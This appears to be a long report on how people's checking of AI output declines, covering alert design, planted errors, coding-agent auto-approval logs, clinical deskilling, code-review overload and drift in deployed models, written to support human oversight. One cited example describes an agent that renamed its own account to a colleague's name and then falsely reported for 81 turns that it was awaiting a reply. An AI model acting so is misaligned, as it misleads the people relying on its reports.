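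Many products instead show the same warning under every answer, such as a note that AI can make mistakes. Like an approval prompt before every command, this warning appears as often on right answers as on wrong ones, so it doesn't help the doctor choose which drafts to check. Her selective alert does help, because it marks the drafts most likely to be wrong.

A general warning can correct a mistaken belief about the system as a whole. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in a medical setting, testing whether warnings stop people from adopting an AI's biases. In one, participants learned how often the AI was wrong, presented as either its accuracy or its risk of error. The researchers conclude that warning people about the risk of error makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In Lee and See's terms, such a warning can improve calibration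 but not resolution, because it does not distinguish one case from another.

Suppose that, after a general warning, the doctor checks 135 of her 1,000 drafts at random. If her checks find 80% of the errors in the drafts she reads, she would catch five or six. In the same time, she would catch 32 by checking the 135 drafts that had a selective alert. Selective alerts are therefore better for deciding which of the day's drafts to check, while general warnings suit people about to use a system for the first time.

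### Ranking alarms in a simulated control room

When many alerts arrive at once, the operator may need help to see which one matters. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Managing the unexpected*, using a simulated formaldehyde plant and 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. One group used an ordinary alarm system, and another used a system that filtered out less critical alarms.

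All participants faced three equipment failures. Two caused few alarms, and the filter made little difference in those. The third caused a flood of alarms while the reactor was at risk of overheating, and participants had to keep it under control for 18 minutes. Fewer participants in the group with the filter let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm, and this group kept the plant stable for longer.

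The same group did worse on one measure, accuracy. In the alarm flood, its members kept the temperature further from the middle of the range in the written procedure. They also silenced and acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms can mean an operator has not noticed the critical one, but this group also made fewer errors, so click counts are as hard to interpret here as they were in the coding experiment.

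The evidence for the filter is modest. The comparison involved 45 people and 31 statistical tests, and one or two tests would be expected to appear significant by chance even if the filter had no effect. The p-value for errors was only just below the usual threshold. The pattern is still plausible, because a filter has little to remove when few alarms sound. The filter could also wrongly hide an important alarm from the operator, a risk the experiment did not set out to measure.

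### Planted test errors

When real errors are rare, an organisation can add fake ones. In airport security, software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray scan of a real bag, then tells the baggage screener whether they noticed the weapon. Anthropic's planted commands were similar, but the company used them to measure attention, not to improve it.

Planted errors might help for two reasons. If people miss errors because errors are rare, planting more should help by itself. In a system that errs in 1% of drafts, four planted errors per 100 would raise the error rate the doctor encounters to about 5%. Under the cost-benefit account, planted errors would change her behavior only if missing one has consequences for her, such as a poor score she has to discuss with a colleague. Penda's practice of telling clinicians how they ranked suggests that such feedback can matter, although Penda also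 coached them in other ways.

Feedback may also teach people what to look for. In the coding-agent experiment, people repaired more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions performed, although practice and suspicion could explain part of the increase. Anthropic's testers each saw only one planted command, so that study cannot show whether regular tests with feedback would have kept their attention from fading.

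Planted errors measure the doctor's attention even if they do not improve it. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her error-catching rate is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. With four planted errors per 100 drafts, the practice would have this estimate after 1,250 drafts. With real errors at a rate of 1%, the practice would need 5,000 drafts to include 50 errors, and it would not know about the ones she missed unless someone audited the drafts.

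The main drawback of planting errors is that people spend time on work that is not real. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a doctor who easily catches absurd doses may still miss one that is wrong but plausible. If the doctor approves a planted draft, the software must withdraw it immediately, before it can reach the pharmacy.

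## Field data and surveys: how checking and skill change over months of use

Most experiments on over-reliance last about an hour. Usage logs, patient records and companies' code archives cover months or years of ordinary work, so researchers can use them to see whether people check less as they get used to an AI system. These records show changes in behaviour fairly well, but they seldom show what share of the AI's errors people catch, because usually nobody knows how many of its outputs were wrong.

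### How supervision of a coding agent changes with experience

People who use Claude Code can approve each of the agent's actions or turn on full auto-approval, which lets it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while users with about 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

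Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

One reading is that users take less care. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. After a long run of harmless actions, users could similarly come to treat approval as a formality, which would fit the 97% approval rate for single prompts.

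Anthropic, which sells the product, instead interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse the next step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

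The interruptions are the main evidence for Anthropic's reading, but many of them have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch. If 30 of 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake, a user who interrupts 90 turns at random will stop about three of the mistakes, while a user who watches closely could stop all 30 with the same 9% interruption rate.

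The comparison between new and experienced users also has problems. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have taken time to set up the product as they wanted it. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

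The agent also changed. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A careful supervisor has less reason to intervene when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions that agents took through its programming interface, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The true figures are probably lower, because the model used to make the estimates sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The gap does not necessarily mean that people chose to trust agents with harder work, since approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

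Anthropic could test which of the two readings is right by showing the same planted error to users with 10, 100 and 750 sessions and comparing how many notice it. More logs of the same kind will be less useful than the earlier ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In August, the company made its automated check the default on most plans, so the absence of manual approval in a session is no longer evidence of the user's choice.

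### Doctors who work without AI after getting used to it

Coding logs show whether people still supervise, but not whether they could still do the work themselves. A study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, comes closer to measuring that ability. Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

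*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined records from four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, it switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived, rather than using the trial's own comparison. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors got used to the software.

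| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Share of patients who were men | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 1.6 to 10.5. The number of adenomas per examination also fell, but this could easily be due to chance. There was no clear difference in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. That is only mildly reassuring, because the doctors found only about 50 before the change and about 40 after, too few to reveal a moderate decline.

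In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter are counted as effects of AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detection. They could not adjust for factors missing from the records, which gave no reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients. Centres that never introduced AI would have made a useful comparison, since a similar fall there would have pointed to another cause.

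Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a loss of ability within about three months would be surprising. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks on the screen. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the bowel lining when AI was on. Such a habit could carry over to days without AI, and a doctor could presumably correct it faster than relearn a skill.

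In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors get less practice at what the tool does reliably and may focus more on other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining to the camera. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

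Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question. They also pointed out that trials would exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in them had come to perform worse without it. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points compared with examinations without it. In the Polish centres, adding 8.1 points to the later rate of 22.4% would give 30.5%, only about 2 points above the same doctors' rate before they had the software.

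By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's results as reassuring. A trial could settle the disagreement by randomly assigning whole centres to introduce AI early or late, then measuring every doctor's performance with the software off.

### People who learn with AI from the start

The Polish doctors had learned their work long before they had AI. A beginner who starts with AI may never acquire the skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a relevant controlled experiment in which people solved logic puzzles in three phases. They worked alone in the first and last phases, and some could ask for simulated AI help in the middle one. People asked more often when help cost them less, and those who had asked for it did worse once it was gone.

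The first phase measured a baseline for each person, which makes the result more informative than a single test at the end. But participants chose whether to ask for help, and those who were tired or losing interest may have asked more and also learned less. A few puzzles are also a poor stand-in for years of training.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. They used Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that does not enforce any restriction on AI. The researchers looked for a pattern in users' practice records that suggests AI use, and compared it with how fast each user's skill grew.

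Among users with no link to teams for the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The researchers found no such relationship among users linked to those teams. Among users who joined the site in the AI era and reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice shifted most towards the pattern associated with AI use tended to do better in tests without AI. The researchers suggest that some people use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising, and that contests which ban AI select the first group. The data are also consistent with talented people doing well whatever tools they use.

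Neither study shows what is happening to skills in ordinary jobs. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to measure. Usage logs cover huge numbers of people but mostly record them using abilities they already have. Experiments can measure whether people acquire new abilities, but only in small groups. The paper argues that nobody is in a good position to see whether AI is eroding learning at scale, and it does not claim that this is happening.

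The same gap would exist in the medical practice from the earlier examples. Suppose a newly qualified doctor joins after the drafting system is in place. She approves as many drafts per hour as her older colleague and receives no more complaints. Bainbridge worried that people in her position would lack the knowledge their older colleagues gained by doing the work by hand, and the practice's records would not show this. The practice could check by asking both doctors to write 20 replies from scratch every few months and comparing the results.

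### When reviewers cannot keep up

An AI system can also reduce checking by producing more work than people have time to review. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

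The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of this rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed company-wide trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase in output at the April 2026 level of AI use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the exact figure is uncertain.

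The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
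| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the change because the totals grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the company had about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

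This looks more like a shortage of time than misplaced trust in AI, which fits the earlier workload explanation better than the complacency one. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. But reviewers had far more code of every kind to check, and the company began to send some of it through AI review and automatic approval.

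An approval without a comment doesn't prove carelessness either, since the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong. The study's quality measures showed no sudden decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. Someone also has to notice a defect before undoing the change that caused it, and people were now reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

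The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. In repositories from before 2022, output rose by only about 12% with AI, and that increase could have been due to chance. Other companies may therefore see smaller gains in output and less pressure on their reviewers.

### More code, but few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study combined public activity with usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI coding tools. The table gives developers' estimated output, as a multiple of their output before adoption, for three generations of tools, from line autocompletion to agents that work alone.

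| Output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong the effect is:

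output = (½ · *x*⁻³ + ½ · *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the work that arrives from the AI-assisted stage, *h* is human effort, and both equal 1 before AI. The exponent −3 is (σ − 1)/σ. With *h* unchanged, output rises by 24% if *x* rises to 2.8, and would rise by only 26% if *x* grew without limit.

Developers who start using a new tool may just be entering a busy period. To allow for this, the researchers matched each adopter with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier. They also ran the analysis on people who bought a GitHub subscription with no AI features. These subscribers' activity jumped and then returned to normal, while the increase after adopting AI tools lasted at least 30 weeks.

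Release counts are an imperfect measure of useful output, because a team that publishes monthly updates may put much more into each one without publishing more often. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use. The study did not record how long people spent reviewing code, so the human bottleneck may include testing, planning or deciding what is worth publishing.

The researchers therefore also looked for benefits to users. From mid-2025, new applications became more common in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but changed little in SourceForge, the fourth marketplace they studied. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new applications failed to attract even a modest audience. Many of the additional applications may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find users.

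The two coding studies differ on why gains grow over time. He et al. found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, but could not separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer et al. followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their output declined and levelled off under two successive models, then rose sharply when a better one appeared, so the researchers attribute the later gains mainly to the models. If that is right, some of the growth in auto-approval in Anthropic's logs may be a sensible response to a more reliable agent. However, Anthropic found that the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew steadily, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that growing trust or more ambitious tasks also contributed.

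### What people report about their own checking

With surveys, researchers can reach workers whose employers do not share logs and ask them why they behave as they do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which includes a survey of developers, describes how the growing volume of AI-assisted code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes a dispute over how to respond. Some people see human review as the obstacle to faster development, and the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code. Others want a person to remain accountable at every step.

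Many of the best-known surveys ask whether people use AI rather than whether they check its output. For example, He et al. cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily, and a 2025 Google report that put adoption at 90%. Google sells AI coding tools and benefits from the impression that everyone uses them.

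Even a direct survey question about checking would produce weak evidence, because people cannot report errors they never noticed. In the coding-agent experiment, most participants who missed a defect were confident in their work, and most could truthfully have said that they had checked it. "I check the output" can mean quickly rerunning one example or carefully testing for the most likely mistake.

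Survey respondents also have reasons to describe themselves as careful, especially if their employer or professional body may see the answers. Even those who answer honestly can misjudge a tool. He et al. note that early code-completion tools had modest or no measurable effects on productivity, although developers viewed them favourably.

Changes over time are even harder to detect with surveys. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example opens the patient's record for every draft in her first year, and her checks find 80% of the errors. Two years later she still opens every record, but she reads it less closely and finds only 40%. If the practice surveys her both times on whether she checks the drafts, she can honestly answer "always". The survey will show no change, even though three times as many errors now reach patients.

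Self-reports are more useful as a source of explanations. Mitchell and colleagues quote developers who find supervising coding agents "stultifying", and cite research in which developers felt distant from the code they had to review. People have little to gain by admitting to boredom, so these accounts are more believable than claims of constant care. If the doctor says she stops reading properly after the fortieth draft, the practice can test this by planting a few errors before and after that point.

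## Monitoring of deployed models: how performance stalls or declines

When people check an AI's output less, results depend more on whether the AI stays as accurate as it was at release. The world can change while the model stays the same, or a hospital can adopt a model that does not suit its patients. People who act on a model's predictions can change the records later used to test it. The supplier of a language-model service can change the product overnight without changing its name. These problems show up in different data, so an organisation that watches only one measure can miss some of them.

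### A fixed model in a changing world

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues simulated what happens when nobody updates a prediction model after release. They used 32 datasets from four industries: weather in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 stocks. They applied four standard model types to each dataset: ridge regression (a form of linear regression), random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network.

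Each simulation picked a random release date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on later data. The researchers ran 20,000 simulations and measured how much the error had grown:

relative error = mean squared error *d* days after training ÷ mean squared error at training

A value of 1 means that the model's squared error is the same as when the model was new. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled, so a typical prediction is off by about 41% more. All the models predicted well at first. The researchers also left out datasets with abrupt changes, where a decline would be expected.

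The models aged in several ways:

- Some barely aged. Errors on one patient dataset and one weather dataset hardly changed for several years, although the data shifted.
- Some declined gradually.
- Some failed suddenly. A neural network predicted accurately for a year and then quickly got worse, while a ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data.
- Some became erratic. The median error stayed fairly low, but the gap between the better and worse results widened.
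- Some followed the seasons. Errors rose and fell over 365 days, even in airport and patient data with no visible seasonal pattern. A neural network for weather had higher peaks of error when it learned from three months of data instead of a full year.

Vela and colleagues found that the performance of two models could decline very differently over time on the same data, so they conclude that changes in the data alone cannot explain when a model fails. A hospital therefore still has to test its model even if its patients seem the same as last year's.

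### What the 91% figure means

In a simulation by Vela and colleagues, model performance degraded in 91% of cases (about 116 of 128). Each case paired one of four model types with one of 32 datasets, 26 of which covered flight delays or stock prices. All the models predicted numbers, and none was a language model. The 91% figure therefore doesn't describe AI products in general, though people often repeat it as if it did.

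The figure also does not measure how severe the decline was. The paper sets no numerical threshold for degradation, so a slight rise in error may count the same as a collapse. Because the simulation left every model unchanged after training, it cannot show how often maintained products decline.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that a good model can lose accuracy without any dramatic change in its surroundings. *Validation is not enough* reports the same problem in real clinical systems. The models kept the same parameters, inputs and intended use, and stayed within one institution, but their performance moved materially away from their validation results. The paper therefore treats a validation result as dependent on the workflow, record-keeping and data systems of its time.

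### A model that fails at a new site

A model can also perform poorly from its first day at a new hospital. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that damages the organs. In 2021, researchers at a large academic centre published a test of the model on their own patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model, which caught one-third, did less than twice as well as chance.

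Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of this first version at different hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

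Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version applied fixed weights to each patient's data, while the second learns from local data and uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Results still varied considerably between institutions, and staff received a great many alerts, most of them false.

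The second version appears much better, but local training may not be the only reason, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis. The studies also evaluate the model in different ways. For example, a study that uses the highest score from a patient's whole stay can credit the model with warnings that came too late to help.

These results show that a hospital cannot rely on accuracy figures from elsewhere, but they do not show that the first version got worse over time. The validation study of the second version recommends that each institution run its own test. The doctor in the earlier example would need one too, even if the supplier could show excellent results from a hundred other practices.

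### When acting on predictions changes the data

A model can appear to be failing when doctors use its predictions to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital's model assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. It flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 60 of the 80.

| | Before doctors act on the model | After they act on it |
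|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 40 |
| Of these, patients the model flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Apparent share of cases caught | 80% | 50% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |

Treatment prevented sepsis in 60 patients the model had flagged, so a routine review would count those predictions as wrong and conclude that the model had deteriorated badly, even though it had not changed. Retraining on the new records could seriously harm the model, because it would learn from those patients that their symptoms were harmless. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the similar example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. The model's predictions seem wrong more often when the drugs work better.

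A hospital could get a clean measurement by hiding the model's output for a random group of patients. This becomes hard to justify once the model is part of normal care, because those patients may receive worse treatment. The hospital could instead track the total number of sepsis cases, which fell from 100 to 40 in this example, but other changes in care could also affect that number.

A model can also stay accurate after release but harm patients. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly on a treatment, so doctors withhold the treatment, and the patients do badly without it. The prediction then looks correct in the records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines such cases. It also finds that a decline in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that using it has helped.

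Over-reliance distorts the data in a similar way. If the doctor's practice counts every unedited draft as correct, the error rate it records is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors she catches. Suppose the system errs in 5% of drafts and she catches 40% of the errors, so she corrects 2% of all drafts. Later the system errs in 10% and she catches only 20% of the errors. She still corrects 2% of drafts, so a warning based on her corrections would not go off, but the share of drafts that reach patients with an error has risen from 3% to 8%.

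### Language-model services that change under the same name

A business that uses a language model over the internet usually has no copy of it, and the supplier can update the model without notice. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

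| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a puzzle about digits | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that need several sources | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |

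Much of the change was in how GPT-4 followed instructions. When asked to reason step by step about prime numbers, the March version wrote an average of 638 characters and the June version about four, usually just "yes" or "no". The June version also put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running, although more of it was correct. On the questions that need several sources, the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the surrounding software could not read. GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, while GPT-4's fell.

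The first version of the paper had reported a more dramatic result. GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that every number in that test was prime. In the essay's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The essay concluded that the model had switched from one guess to the other and had lost no mathematical ability. It distinguishes a model's capabilities, which stay largely the same after its main training, from its behaviour, which companies regularly adjust.

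Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points to 33. The remaining drop may partly reflect which composites they chose. AI as Normal Technology had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised paper drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could often recognise these as composite even if it could not properly test harder numbers.

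For someone whose software depends on the model, code that no longer runs causes the same disruption whether the model has lost a capability or only changed its behaviour. Drift was not always this large. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers to fixed questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly, and Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it found as below 5%.

More recent models have changed too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5, run about two months apart under the same model name in OpenAI's API. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and in October the ratio had reversed. The August figures came from the benchmark's original results, so the methods may have differed slightly. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes this a less likely explanation for the change.

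Changes in a model's behavior can also be brief. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions day after day. On six days in September 2026, the model gave a different date for the end of its training data, wrote comments about 16% longer, and rated political reforms as having smaller effects. The researchers infer that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but here they changed on exactly the same days as its other answers.

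*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticizes the earlier drift studies it reviews, including Chen's, for not stating the smallest change they could have detected. Models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. When Chen and colleagues repeated an opinion survey on the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed from its first run, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, which is well above that variation, but a 5% change would have been hard to interpret.

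### What suppliers found after users complained

Outside tests can show that a service has changed, but they seldom show why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models' responses in August and September 2025. All three faults were outside the models.

| Fault | Effect | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts | Worse answers | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
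| A wrong setting on some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Three models, for between four days and just over a week |
| A software error in choosing the next piece of text | The most likely choice sometimes disappeared | Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models |

About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Their later messages were then likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

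Faults like these barely show up in an average. If a misdirected request were 20 percentage points more likely to fail, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. Anthropic adds that its tests were noisy, that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred.

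Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another decline, in March and April 2026, this time caused by three deliberate changes to the product. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. It then tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Finally, it told the model to keep its text short, which lowered scores by 3% on one of the broader tests the company ran afterwards. Developers who used the same models through the API saw no decline, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

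InfoQ (2026) reports an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the agent had begun doing less research before editing files and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings match the symptoms Anthropic described, although the company's account does not confirm all her claims.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) lists several small ones, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected the agent to more and more outside tools, although the team's tests favoured simple setups. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used the agent.

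All three accounts come from companies with reputations to protect, and outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. But each company admits that users complained before its own tests showed a problem. However, AI as Normal Technology notes that complaints can increase even when quality stays the same, because people who use a chatbot more also notice more of its limitations.

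### Decline within one long conversation or agent run

A model may also do worse late in a session than at the start. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a session in OpenAI's Codex nearly fills this window, the software prompts the model to summarise the conversation, clears the window and continues from the summary. OpenAI calls this compaction, and its tests confirmed that performance falls as compactions in a session increase. The share of sessions with compaction was also growing, so average quality could have fallen even with an unchanged model. OpenAI altered the software to avoid summarising earlier summaries and now advises users to start new conversations when they can.

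Long runs can fail because early errors go uncorrected, as well as because information is lost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

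One of the paper's examples shows how a single mistake can use up a whole run. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its later steps were useless, but nothing suggests its abilities had declined by then.

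Long runs would fail more often than short ones even if the model never got worse. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that nobody corrects, a 10-step run has a 90% chance of avoiding one, and a 100-step run has a 37% chance. Performance declines within a run when the chance of a mistake per step goes up. To measure this, a tester can give the same task to a fresh session and to one with a long history. OpenAI's result on compactions is closer to this comparison than the study by Wang and colleagues, which covers only failed runs and so cannot show how often long runs fail. That study also used a language model for annotation, and in 37 of 88 runs the model placed the origin of the failure earlier than the decisive mistake that human labellers had marked.

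### Scoring outputs against known outcomes

The most direct way to detect a decline is to take a random sample of outputs, find the correct answer for each and calculate the error rate. The sample has to include outputs that nobody questioned. In the doctor's practice, a colleague could check 200 of each week's drafts against the patients' records, which would take 10 hours at 3 minutes each.

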